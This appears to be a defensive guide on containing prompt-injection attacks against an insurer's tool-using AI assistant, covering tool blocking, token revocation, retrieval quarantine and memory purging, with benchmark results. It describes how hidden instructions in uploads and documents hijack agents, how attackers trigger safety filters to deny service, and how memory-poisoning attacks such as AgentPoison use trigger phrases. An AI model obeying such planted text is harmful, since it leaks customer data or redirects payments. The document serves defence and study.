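**Some harm happens all at once and cannot be undone.** An hourly rate suits a slow theft, but an assistant can email a customer list in seconds. Restricting it afterwards recovers nothing, and until then the whole loss may be only seconds away. A 1% chance of a $2 million leak within the hour is worth $20,000 to prevent, ten times the cost of level 2. An average also leaves out who suffers, and the customers whose details leak never agreed to the risk. For such harm, the insurer is better off with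 a fixed rule that moves the assistant to level 2 as soon as it tries to read a stranger's record or change bank details without authority.

**The cost can also jump.** Level 2 costs $2,000 an hour only while staff can answer urgent claims in time. If their queue overflows, people may be in danger, and the figure is no longer a useful estimate. The analyst should therefore check the length of the queue before ordering Level 2, or at least immediately afterwards.

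### Containing first and investigating in parallel

In a post on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft advises responders to stop ongoing harm before they finish investigating, for example by disabling a feature or limiting access while they work out how far the problem extends. An AI system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews one, and its faults often have no single cause that can be found quickly. Microsoft's own teams aim to reduce active harm within the first hour, widen the protections over the next 24 hours, and fix the source after that.

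The post also argues that escalating needlessly does little harm, while escalating late can do a great deal. This is sound advice about telling a colleague, but it doesn't transfer directly to restricting an assistant, which costs the insurer money and may delay someone who needs a tow truck. The argument is based on Microsoft's experience, and the post gives no measurements. For an assistant that can leak data in seconds, the argument seems right whenever the restriction is narrow enough to cause little expense or delay.

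The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) once published a list of criteria for this choice. Revision 2 of its incident handling guide, SP 800-61, dates from 2012 and tells responders to weigh:

- the potential damage and theft;
- the need to preserve evidence;
- the availability of services;
- the time and resources that the measure requires;
- its effectiveness, whether partial or full;
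- how long it will stay in place.

Revision 3 replaced that guide in April 2025. It is organised around the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, including the containment of incidents, and leaves most procedural detail to other resources. The older list is no longer official, but it is still a useful check on the decision rule, which covers damage, availability and effectiveness but not evidence. The analyst should save a copy of a conversation or upload before clearing or deleting it, because otherwise the insurer may never learn what the hostile text said.

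### Restricting one conversation, one source or everything

With 109 alerts a day, the insurer can't respond to each one with level 2. If the alerts arrived at random and each triggered half an hour of level 2, the assistant would be read-only for about 90% of the day, which would cost about $43,000. Holding back the flagged item and passing only that customer's conversation to staff would cost $25 per alert, or about $2,700 a day. That cost is reasonable even though most alerts are false.

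The right scope depends on where the hostile text may have gone:

- **One conversation**, if the text arrived in an upload that no other conversation has read.
- **One source, for everybody**, if other conversations read it too, as they would a shared help article.
- **One tool, for everybody**, if the tool has done something it shouldn't and nobody knows which text was responsible.
- **The whole assistant**, if strange calls appear in conversations with nothing in common, or the analyst can't tell how far the text has spread.

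Blocking one user is often a weak defense. The claimant may be innocent, as in the case of the garage's estimate, and a guilty one can open another account. Blocking makes more sense when one account keeps submitting revised versions of the same attack.

### Automatic and human triggers

Software can restrict an assistant in seconds, whereas a person may need ten minutes to look at the evidence. If the probability of a working attack really is 8%, waiting those ten minutes costs the insurer an average of $1,200 in losses that level 2 would have prevented. Ten minutes at level 2 costs about $330. Restricting automatically and having the person review the decision afterwards is therefore cheaper when the probability is above the break-even point.

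Automatic restriction can itself cause an outage. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes research on Microsoft software that disables accounts when it detects an attack. Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, simulated an attack in a test network. It was convincing enough that the software disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain.

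Enriquez also recounts a 2025 incident in which the software responded correctly to a stolen password by locking accounts and forcing resets. The security staff didn't realise these actions were automatic, mistook them for signs of a spreading attack, and declared an emergency.

Neither case involved a language model assistant, but an insurer that automates its switches could easily repeat both. The switch should show on the analyst's screen what it did and why. It should not be able to lock out the analyst, or to go beyond level 2 without a person. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but it recommends leaving the automatic response on and adjusting it for particular groups, because even a few minutes' delay can be damaging. Administrators can exclude users or devices from the response and reverse its actions.

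A sensible division of work is to let software impose narrow restrictions on weak evidence and wide ones only on strong evidence, and to have people decide whether to extend, widen or lift them.

### Attackers who want the degraded mode

An attacker can also try to trigger the restrictions. Setting off a detector is much easier than making a good model obey, so somebody who can't steal anything may still push the insurer to level 2. That alone costs money and delays customers. If staff then start changing bank details by hand in a hurry, an attacker may also find it easier to deceive them by telephone.

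Several experiments show that attackers can use safety checks to deny service. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, inserted short, innocent-looking text into ordinary requests. With access to the inner workings of the safety filter Llama Guard 3, they made it reject more than 97% of harmless requests. With GPT-4o, which they could only query from outside, the rejection rate was below 16%. The attack is harder than these rates suggest, because the attacker must first get the text into other people's requests, for example by tampering with their software. Zhang and colleagues advise checking the system by hand when many requests start to fail.

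An attacker needs less access to plant a document. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added a single document to a collection that an assistant searched for answers. The assistant then declined to answer one chosen question, either claiming to lack information or calling the answer unsafe. It never retrieved the document for unrelated questions, so a general test of the service could easily miss the problem. The attacker had to know the wording of the question, and most of the tests used small models that are now old. Models with better safety scores tended to be more vulnerable, since those scores partly reward refusal.

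Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, overloaded a safety check so that it could not finish in time. When the system blocked every action the check had not finished reviewing, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and a shopping agent completed three of its ten tasks instead of the usual five. When the system allowed those actions, a payment went through without review. The test was small, but it shows a real dilemma between blocking useful work and allowing unreviewed actions.

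Broader filters won't remove this weakness. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much safety filters contribute to refusals, warns that broader filters also block more harmless traffic, which gives an attacker another way to deny service.

Limiting the scope of a restriction is the most useful of three measures that make it less rewarding for an attacker to trigger one. If a hostile upload restricts the assistant only in the conversation that contains it, the attacker mostly denies service to themselves.

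A time limit keeps a forgotten or mistaken restriction from lasting all day. The insurer could set an automatic move to level 2 to lapse after 30 minutes unless the analyst confirms it. An attacker could wait out the 30 minutes, so the software should prompt the analyst to decide shortly before the limit and keep the suspicious item blocked whether or not the restriction lapses. A restriction that a person has confirmed should have no time limit and should end only when evidence supports lifting it.

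The third measure is to require two independent signals before restricting everybody. Suppose that half of the hostile items the detector catches also lead to a forbidden tool call, and that such a call follows only 1% of its false alarms. About 5.5 of the 109 alerts would then have both signals, and 4.5 of those would be real, which raises the share of real alerts from 8% to 82%. However, half of the attacks the detector catches would no longer trigger the wider restriction, so the fixed rule about strangers' records and bank details should still require only one signal.

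The two signals must be independent, so a second text detector would be a poor choice. All three that Biswas tested had the same blind spot, and a language model used as a fourth detector also missed 80% of the hidden instructions. The tool-call record is better because it comes from ordinary software and shows what the assistant did. It also makes the restriction harder for an attacker to force. An attacker can set off the text detector at will, but can produce the second signal only by getting the assistant to misbehave, in which case the insurer should restrict it anyway.

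## Restricting tool calls, credentials and outbound channels

Once the analyst orders level 1 (one tool or source off) or level 2 (read-only), somebody has to carry out the order, and the sequence matters. An email that has gone out can't come back, whereas staff can usually correct a changed address tomorrow. The insurer works in this order:

1. **Save the evidence:** the suspicious conversation, the hostile file, the log of tool calls, and the instructions and settings in force.
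2. **Block outbound channels:** email, web requests and remotely loaded images. Payments belong here too, because money can be as hard to recover as data.
3. **Block the other write actions**, such as changes to claim files and addresses.
4. **Narrow read access** to the signed-in customer's record.
5. **Revoke the credentials** behind the tools that are now off.
6. **Deal with jobs** that are running, queued or scheduled.

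This order is based on reasoning about which harms can be undone, not on an experiment.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) advises saving evidence first, even though data could be leaving in the meantime, because a model may not give the same output twice, so nobody can recreate the incident later. But copying shouldn't delay step 2 by more than a few seconds. Refusing a tool's calls deletes nothing, so the copying can continue during steps 2 to 4. It should finish before steps 5 and 6, since revoking an account or cancelling a job may erase its history. The simplest arrangement is one switch that starts the copying and applies steps 2 to 4 together.

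### Why the block belongs in the software that executes calls

The model only requests a tool call, and a separate program, the executor, carries it out. The operator can instruct the model not to request a call or set the executor to block it, but only the block works if the model is already following the attacker's instructions.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated assistant for network engineers. It ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three small models, with hostile instructions hidden in tickets, logs and messages.

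| Protection | Attacks ending in an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Written safety instructions | 25.6% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 18.3% |
| Second check by the same model | 10.0% |
| Executor refuses every configuration change | 5.0% |
| Executor checks each change against approval records | 0% |

With the written instructions, Llama 3.1 still took an unsafe action in 4% of attacks and Qwen 2.5 did in 64%, so an operator can't assume that wording tested on one model will protect another.

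In a separate test, refusing every configuration change also blocked all 30 legitimate changes. Checking changes against approval records allowed all 30, assuming the attacker could not alter the records. For the insurer, the approval check is better if someone has built it before an attack. Otherwise, refusing every change is the option the insurer can apply quickly.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, 2026) reports a test in which two small Qwen models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but a monitor outside the model let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. With a written warning, the smaller model still obeyed the attacker 65% of the time, compared with 67% without it. Current frontier models request such actions much less often.

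Rules that block tool calls can also be faulty. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into rules for an executor. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two login tools. Automatic checks found structural faults in 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer.

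Yu and colleagues also replayed their rules over records of ordinary work and found that one rule refused 96% of the calls it governed in successful tasks. Before any attack, the insurer can likewise run last month's tool calls through its level 2 rules and check which calls the rules would have refused.

### Hiding a tool, denying its calls and revoking its token

A control panel may show a tool as "off" when any one of three different things has happened.

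| Measure | What changes | What may still work for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tool | The model no longer receives its description | A call by name, if the executor still accepts it |
| Deny its calls | The executor refuses every request | Any other program that holds the token, including an attacker's copy |
| Revoke its token | The system behind the tool, such as the mail server, rejects that token from everybody | Other tokens for the same system, and sometimes short-lived ones issued earlier |

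Hiding tools from an agent can work well. In a pilot experiment in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), software showed an agent only about 2.4 tools per task, and none of 108 attacks succeeded, compared with 14.8% in the standard setup. The tools the attacker needed were mostly missing. But when the experimenter added a hostile tool whose description said it must always be selected, the model choosing the tools included it in all 39 tasks. The paper therefore warns against treating tool selection as authorisation.

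*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that an agent can't call a tool outside its permitted set, however the attacker words the injection. That is true only if the executor enforces the set, because an old conversation may still contain the name of a removed tool, and the model can generate another call to it.

Denying calls closes that gap, but Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kairos* that a check on declared tools doesn't cover a script that the agent writes and runs itself. An assistant that can run code also needs blocks on its network and file access.

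The insurer uses all three measures. Hiding tools keeps the model from attempting calls that would be denied, denying the calls provides the security, and revoking credentials protects against a copied token or a mistake in the executor.

### Sorting tools by what they read, change and reveal

The operator needs to decide in advance which tools to block first. Shayoni and colleagues use four classes: low-risk reads, sensitive reads, low-risk writes and high-impact writes. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) publishes labels for individual email and banking tools, including action type, sensitivity and privacy. It rates reading received email as highly sensitive and sending email as moderately sensitive.

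During an injection attack, the insurer should usually block outbound channels first, because data leaks through them. It therefore asks what each tool reads and changes, and who can see the result. Who can see the result also matters in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for a ChatGPT security setting.

| Tool | What it reads | What it changes | Who can see the result | At level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
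| Claim lookup | Claims, contact and bank details | Nothing | The customer, through the reply | On, for the signed-in customer only |
| Payment | The payee's account details | Moves money out | The payee | Off |
| Email | Nothing by itself; sends text from the conversation | Sends a message | Whoever receives it | Off |
| Address change | The current address | The customer record | Staff, and later whoever receives the post | Off |
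| Web fetch | Outside pages, possibly hostile | Nothing in the insurer's records | The outside server, which sees the requested address | Off |

Two of these tools are easy to misclassify. Web fetch is an outbound channel, although it looks like a harmless read. An address change that looks internal may send the next settlement cheque to the attacker.

Claim lookup stays on, so its inputs and outputs need limits. The executor should take the customer number from the login, never from the model's request, and remove bank details before returning the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats these as separate controls, one on the contents of a call and one on the data returned. It adds a limit on what a second agent may inherit, which matters if the assistant can delegate work.

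The insurer could keep email at level 1 for urgent claims if the executor allowed only contracted repair firms as recipients and a fixed message containing the claim number and location. Requiring staff to approve every message may not be enough on its own. In the simulation that Aljumaily describes, human approval failed as the only barrier when an attacker flooded reviewers with requests, unless software capped the number of requests. The simulation relied on assumptions about how people behave and did not test real staff.

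### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is a product example of the same approach. It limits outbound network requests so that a successful injection has fewer ways to carry data away. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the restrictions as deterministic, which means that they don't depend on the model's judgement. According to the current help page, the mode has these effects:

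- **Switched off:** deep research, agent mode, file downloads for data analysis, and network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.
- **Limited:** web browsing, which uses only cached pages, and images, which ChatGPT may not display in ordinary replies or fetch from the web.
- **Left alone:** memory, file uploads, conversation sharing, and network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

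An organisation that also uses Codex therefore has to restrict it separately.

On personal accounts and small self-service business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks both live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections. The user can turn it off for a single chat. In a managed workspace, administrators assign people to a Lockdown Mode role and choose which connected apps and actions those people can still use. The mode doesn't switch off every app there, so its protection depends on those choices. Its restrictions override permissions from a person's other roles, which would be useful in an emergency.

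OpenAI gives administrators two grades of risk for app actions:

| Grade | App actions |
|---|---|
| High: not recommended | Any action in an untrusted app; write actions in a trusted app where the wrong people might see the effect |
| Medium: use with caution | Reading from a trusted app; reading from an administrator's index; write actions whose effects only trusted people can see |

No app action has a low grade. Reading gets a medium grade because it can supply the data an attacker wants to steal, even if it can't send that data anywhere.

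These grades work better for data theft than for tampering. An address change that only the insurer's staff could see would count as medium risk, even though it could redirect a customer's money. The insurer therefore also needs to grade each write action by the damage it could do.

OpenAI also warns that hostile text in an uploaded file or cached page can still make an answer wrong. A customer could be told the wrong status for their claim even if every outbound channel were blocked.

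Lockdown Mode is an optional standing setting, not an incident procedure. The help page doesn't cover when to turn it on during an attack, how to save evidence, or how to revoke tokens and stop queued jobs. An administrator could prepare the role in advance and assign everyone to it when an attack begins. The organisation would first need to measure how long this switch takes, as with its other switches.

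### Containment advice from CoSAI and OWASP

CoSAI's framework comes closer to an incident procedure. It lists containment measures by type of system:

| Type of system | CoSAI's containment measures |
|---|---|
| Model only | Validate inputs, filter content, reduce the randomness of outputs |
| Model with memory | Reset memory, isolate sessions, delete conversation history |
| Model that retrieves documents | Quarantine the data source, check retrieved results |
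| Agent with tools | Disable tools, strengthen authorisation, check for excess permissions |
| Agent with tools and retrieval | Combine the measures above and secure the connections between parts |

The insurer's assistant belongs in the last row, so it needs measures from several other rows. Disabling a tool is stronger than reducing randomness because it removes the action altogether. Reducing randomness makes a model's output more predictable, but the model can still follow an attacker's instructions.

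CoSAI also provides a sample playbook for injection, which branches by the source of the hostile text. The response is to quarantine the session if a user typed the text, filter or re-rank the documents if it came from a retrieved document, and take the agent offline if it was in the agent's configuration. In the garage estimate case, filtering or re-ranking the documents would leave the email tool on. The insurer should restrict the tools as well, because a filter may miss another copy of the text. The playbook also has no step for copying evidence before containment, even though the framework recommends it.

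OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, covers attacks on AI systems more broadly in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). The guide's containment measures include quarantining suspicious sessions, limiting the number of queries and restricting access roles. Its list for such attacks doesn't mention switching off individual tools, so an operator couldn't use the guide alone to move the insurer to level 2. Both documents give professional advice but no measurements of how well the steps work.

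### What limiting tools costs in completed work

Experiments on defences that are always on give some idea of how much these restrictions reduce task completion. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and 629 attack cases, reported an early result for a tool filter, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before reading any untrusted text. With GPT-4o, the filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, mainly because many tasks only required reading while the attacks required writing. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results on 76 of the tasks and found that 6.5% of attacks succeeded and that the model completed 69.7% of tasks when there was no attack.

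The filter fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. It also fails when the tools needed for the task are enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases, so the insurer's lookup tool needs tighter limits even at level 2. *AgentDojo* also warns that an attacker could plant instructions for the agent to wait for a later task that brings the right tools, so a hijacked conversation may become dangerous again when a restriction ends.

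CaMeL, a 2025 design, separates planning from reading untrusted material. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model extracts values from the untrusted material but can't change the plan. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and tracks where each value came from and who may see it. Yu and colleagues cite CaMeL's main published result as 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

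Later systems tried to keep more of the work going. In Progent, a model writes permissions for each task and software enforces them. DRIFT starts with a plan but checks whether departures from it are legitimate. Kairos, built by Hempel and colleagues, allows actions based on trusted information and holds doubtful ones until a second model decides. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested several earlier defences on 60 longer tasks in which the agent has to change its plan partway through.

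| Test and agent model | Restriction | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 (Hempel and colleagues) | None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| | Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| | Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, Gemma 4 26B (Yu and colleagues) | None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| | Fixed rules in the executor | 0.0% | 70.8% |
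| AgentDyn, GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| | Tool filter | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| | DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o (Hempel and colleagues) | Kairos | 1.7% | 51.7% |

How much a tool filter interferes with an agent's work depends heavily on the task. Agents using the filter completed most tasks in AgentDojo but only 8.3% in AgentDyn, because the filter removed tools that looked unnecessary at the start but turned out to be essential. The insurer's status lookups are more like the AgentDojo tasks, and urgent claims are more like those in AgentDyn, which fits the insurer's plan to keep lookups at level 2 and send urgent claims to staff.

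CaMeL's two AgentDojo completion rates also differ widely: the published figure is 77%, while Hempel and colleagues measured 38.0%. They used another model and allowed no human approvals, which may explain part of the gap. An organisation can't assume that its own completion rate will match one from someone else's test.

Refusing every doubtful action can also leave many tasks unfinished. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse all such actions, its completion rate fell from 85.1% to 42.7% with no measurable gain in security. In a degraded mode, an organization with enough staff could have them review doubtful actions in place of the second model.

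In one case from the banking test, much like the garage's estimate, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. Yu and colleagues' fixed rules blocked payments to both the attacker's account and the genuine one. A person would have to check the number with the payee some other way.

These rates mostly come from fixed attacks. Hempel and colleagues also tested Kairos on *AutoDojo* (2026), where an automated attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against Kairos, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacker could see only whether each attempt worked, so one who knew more about the defence might do better.

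In *LivePI* (2026), a two-layer defence stopped every attack in the test. During ordinary work, it reviewed only 8 of 899 tool calls and blocked one. This is encouraging, but these counts measure interruptions, not completed tasks, and a single blocked call could still prevent the assistant from sending a tow truck.

### Revoking credentials

Every tool should have its own token, with no more access than the tool needs. If email and claim lookup share an account, revoking it will stop both, and the insurer will lose the lookups that level 2 should preserve. The operator also needs a list of each tool's token and who can revoke it, because the token may belong to a supplier.

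Revoking a token makes it stop working, while rotating it also issues a replacement. For attacks on AI systems, OWASP recommends rotating the keys and tokens used during the exposure as part of eradication, which follows containment. The insurer revokes a tool's token earlier, because a tool that is off doesn't need a working one. The insurer issues the replacement only when it is ready to restore the tool.

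Some services check a token with the issuer on every request, but others keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, sometimes for an hour. The insurer should therefore try the old token directly against the mail server or payment system, because a refusal by the assistant's executor doesn't show that the service itself would reject the token.

Customers of Drift, Salesloft's sales chat product, could connect it to their Salesforce accounts. According to Google's threat intelligence team, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many of those accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the active tokens for the connection.

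The attackers had the tokens and could call Salesforce directly, so they used no prompt injection and didn't need a model. Hiding Drift's tools or denying its calls would have made no difference.

Mass revocation disconnected every customer who used the connection, whether or not anyone had stolen their data, and it couldn't recover data already stolen. The attackers had searched that data for passwords and keys to other systems, which customers had to replace separately. Google later advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. An insurer that finds one stolen token should likewise check what else the thief could have read with it.

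### Running, queued and scheduled jobs

Blocking new tool calls doesn't stop work that the assistant has already handed to another system. Suppose the hostile estimate arrives at 14:00, an alert follows at 14:20, and the insurer moves to level 2 at 14:22. By then the assistant has placed three payments in the bank's 18:00 batch and scheduled a weekly email of claim details. Switching off the payment and email tools stops neither the payments nor the emails, because other systems will now send them.

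The operator should look at everything the assistant started since the hostile text arrived at 14:00, not just since the alert. If nobody knows when the text arrived, the operator has to look further back.

Running jobs should stop before their next tool call. The operator then records which steps are complete, because a job may have changed a customer's address but not yet sent the usual confirmation. Restarting the job later without this record could repeat a payment.

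The insurer should hold queued jobs rather than delete them. It can withdraw the three payments from the batch while staff check them against the claim files. Staff should check requests on urgent claims first, since the same queue may contain a genuine request for a tow truck.

Scheduled jobs need a separate search, because they may run days later under their own credentials. The insurer disables every schedule that the assistant created or changed during the suspicious period, including the weekly email. It also configures the executor to discard refused calls. Otherwise, automatic retries could send the attacker's email as soon as the tool is available again.

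Hempel and colleagues offer a useful way to decide which of an agent's actions a system can hold. The system can keep a file change in a temporary copy and later apply or discard it, and it can delay an outgoing message if the agent needs only a confirmation to continue. But if the agent needs an answer from an outside server, somebody must approve or reject the request before it is sent.

Holding actions also reduces the number of tasks that get finished. In the AgentDyn test, tasks that continued past one held action were completed at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more were completed at 62%. For the insurer, passing a job with several doubtful steps to a person is probably better than leaving it half-finished in a queue.

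If queued and scheduled jobs don't pass through the executor's block, the operator should freeze them at step 2, together with the outbound channels, instead of waiting until step 6. The operator can review them afterwards.

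## Disabling retrieval connectors and clearing memory

With the outbound channels and write tools off, hostile text can do much less harm, but the model may still read it in the next conversation. The text can then make answers wrong, and it can restart the attack when the tools are turned back on. The operator therefore has to find where the text has spread and stop the model from reading it there.

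### How a document reaches the model

Suppose one of the insurer's approved garages sends in a new price list. Staff save it in a shared document store, which the assistant searches for every customer. An attacker who controls the garage's computer has hidden instructions on page 7. They reach the model in five steps:

1. **Copying.** At 14:00 the connector finds the new file and copies its text, hidden lines included.
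2. **Splitting.** Software cuts the text into passages of a few hundred words, because the model can't read the whole store for every question.
3. **Indexing.** The software files each passage in an index. A keyword index records the words in the passage. A vector index records a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search can also find passages with different wording.
4. **Searching.** A customer asks what a new windscreen costs, and the software picks the passages that match best.
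5. **Placing in the prompt.** The software puts those passages next to the question for the model to read.

This connector only copies documents, so switching it off at 14:22 leaves the 14:00 copy in place, and the assistant could go on finding the hostile passage for weeks. Other connectors fetch documents live when somebody asks a question, and switching one off stops retrieval from its source at once. The operator needs to know which kind each source uses. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises responders to disable an affected source, for example by no longer indexing or querying it. Because the price list has already been copied, only stopping the queries would help.

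### Where the text can remain

| Place | How hostile text gets there | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Step 3 above | Removes the passages |
| Caches | Software keeps fetched pages, search results or finished answers to save time | Empties them |
| Conversation history | The model receives the earlier messages again with each new question | Closes every conversation that retrieved the text |
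| Saved memory | The assistant stores a "fact" that came from the passage | Suspends memory, then purges it |
| Summaries | The assistant writes notes for staff or for a claim file | Has staff check them |
| Other agents' notes | One agent passes its results to another | Repeats the search in each agent |

The last three places are the hardest to clean because the model may have reworded the text. An instruction to send settlement letters to an outside address could survive in a summary as "the garage's accounts office receives copies of all settlements", and a search for the original wording would miss it.

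A better method is to check a log of what the assistant retrieved in each conversation. The Isle of Man guidance recommends logging the identity of every retrieved document and the connector it came through. Suppose the insurer's log shows that the assistant retrieved the hostile passage in 30 conversations between 14:00 and 14:22. Staff can close those 30 and check anything the assistant wrote during them. Without the log, all 220 conversations from those 22 minutes of a peak hour are suspect.

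Level 2 (read-only) leaves the claim lookup tool on, so if the assistant wrote a contaminated summary into a claim file, the lookup will return it to the assistant's context. At level 2, the tool should return only fixed fields, such as status, dates and amounts, and leave out free-text notes.

### Five ways to restrict retrieval

| Choice | What it stops | What it leaves | What the insurer loses |
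|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine one document | New searches finding that document | Other copies and reworded versions | Answers about garage prices |
| Disable one source | New searches finding anything from that source | The same text in other sources | Every answer that depended on the source |
| Stop new indexing | New hostile text coming in | Everything already in the index | Freshness, a little more each hour |
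| Serve from a reviewed copy | Hostile text that arrived after the copy date, found or not | Older hostile text that reviewers missed | Answers that the copy doesn't cover |
| Disable all retrieval | Every passage from every document | Conversation history and memory | Nearly all answers about the company's own products and rules |

None of these choices cleans conversation history or memory, which the operator has to deal with separately.

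Stopping new indexing is weak protection on its own, and it can make cleanup harder. Many connectors remove a document from the index the next time they check the store and find the file gone. If the operator has stopped that check, the hostile passage will stay searchable even after staff delete the price list from the store, so the operator has to remove the passage from the index directly.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has a playbook for poisoned retrieval that corresponds to the first row. Responders remove the suspect item from the index, alert the people who maintain its labels, and have a person correct the labels before anyone rebuilds the index. CoSAI based the playbook on an attack on recommendation systems that changes an item's tags but not its title or description. A reviewer who reads only the body of a document could therefore approve a poisoned one.

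Quarantining the price list is a good first move because it takes seconds and has almost no downside. The insurer should switch to a reviewed copy if the same lines appear in a second document, or if nobody can explain how they got in.

Having the assistant read cached web pages removes one way for data to leak, because it sends no live requests. A cached page still contains any hidden instructions that were on the live page, as with Lockdown Mode's cached browsing, and is safer to read only if it has been reviewed.

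### Choosing a copy from before the attack

A clean copy has to date from before the hostile text first came in, which may be long before the first alert. In the three-week attack that Meghnagi and colleagues describe, an organisation that kept seven daily copies would have had no clean copy left.

To date the copy, the operator can:

1. Look up when the connector first copied the hostile passage. The "last modified" date inside the file proves little, because whoever made the file can set it.
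2. Search older copies for the same lines and for other documents from the same sender. This search should cover the text that the model receives, since white lettering doesn't show on the page.
3. Take the newest copy from before the earliest trace, and go back further if the trail is unclear.
4. Keep that copy read-only and disconnected from the connector, which would otherwise overwrite it.

An older copy is more likely to be free of injected text, but more of its articles may be out of date. Suppose the store holds 2,000 articles and staff change 10 a day. A copy from 30 days ago could be out of date on as many as 300 articles, or 15%. Checking 300 changes at two minutes each would take 10 hours of work, so five people could bring the copy up to date in two hours.

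The insurer could also check the changes every day, before any attack. Each check takes 20 minutes and keeps the reviewed copy no more than a day behind. Level 2 would then be much easier to enter, since the copy would always be ready.

### Containing memory

An attacker can plant misleading records in an assistant's memory without direct access to it. CoSAI describes an attack called MINJA, in which a user with ordinary permissions asks harmless-looking questions that lead an agent to save misleading reasoning. When another user later asks about the same patient or product, the agent retrieves the saved record and copies its reasoning. In one of CoSAI's examples, a shopping agent gives other shoppers biased recommendations. The attack depends on users sharing a memory, so the insurer should keep each customer's memory separate even when no attack is under way.

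During an incident, the order matters:

1. **Isolate sessions.** No conversation may read another conversation's history or any saved memory.
2. **Suspend writing.** Otherwise an open conversation that contains the hostile text could save it again after the purge.
3. **Preserve a forensic copy.** It should show when each entry was written, by which conversation, and which later ones read it. CoSAI also lists the state of the vector database among the evidence to save. No assistant should be able to search this copy.
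4. **Purge.** Only now does the operator delete anything.

CoSAI's memory playbook has similar steps. Responders suspend access to the suspicious part of the memory, take the session away from users, send the security team a snapshot, and analyse the entries before deleting or relabelling them. They reset the agent if the attack affected its planning. The playbook has no step for suspending writes elsewhere, so the insurer needs to add one.

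A third playbook covers AgentPoison, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory or document index and retrieves them with a trigger phrase. Responders isolate the records for a person to inspect, then purge them, update the index and reset the agent.

All three playbooks start with a detector and end if it finds nothing, which is a serious weakness against AgentPoison. According to CoSAI's summary, the trigger phrase retrieved the planted records at least 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded at least 63% of the time. The phrase read naturally enough to pass common filters, and accuracy on ordinary requests fell by no more than 1%, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the attack too.

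After a confirmed injection, the insurer should therefore choose which memory entries to delete by their date and origin, not by how suspicious they look. It deletes everything that the 30 affected conversations saved or, if the log can't identify those conversations, everything saved since 14:00.

Clearing memory is a small loss for most customers, who will have to repeat themselves. But a memory entry may record that a customer is deaf and needs written replies. Information like that belongs in the customer record, and staff can enter it there by hand from the forensic copy.

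### What answers lose without retrieval

*ENTLORE* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested eight models on 907 questions about 2,341 anonymised company documents. *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks, 2026) tested frontier models on 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. The figures below are average shares of correct answers.

| Questions | No documents | Search over the documents | Right documents supplied |
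|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated in one document (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.6% | 62.4% | 87.4% |
| Answer combines several documents (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.0% | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| Answer implied but never stated (Zheng and colleagues) | 7.9% | 34.0% | 69.6% |
| Treasury bulletins (*OfficeQA Pro*) | Under 5% | 34.1% | – |

Models scored under 12% on questions about the Treasury bulletins when they could search the web but didn't have the collection itself, even though the bulletins are public. A model that has lost access to its documents is unlikely to recover the answers from its training or from a general search.

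In a normal peak hour, the insurer's assistant resolves 270 general questions. If accuracy fell as sharply as in the first row, it would resolve only about 3, and staff would handle the other 267 at $25 each, or about $6,700. This is close to the worst case, because some customers only ask what an excess is, which any model can explain. Serving from a reviewed copy sends only 50 general questions to staff, which costs $1,250.

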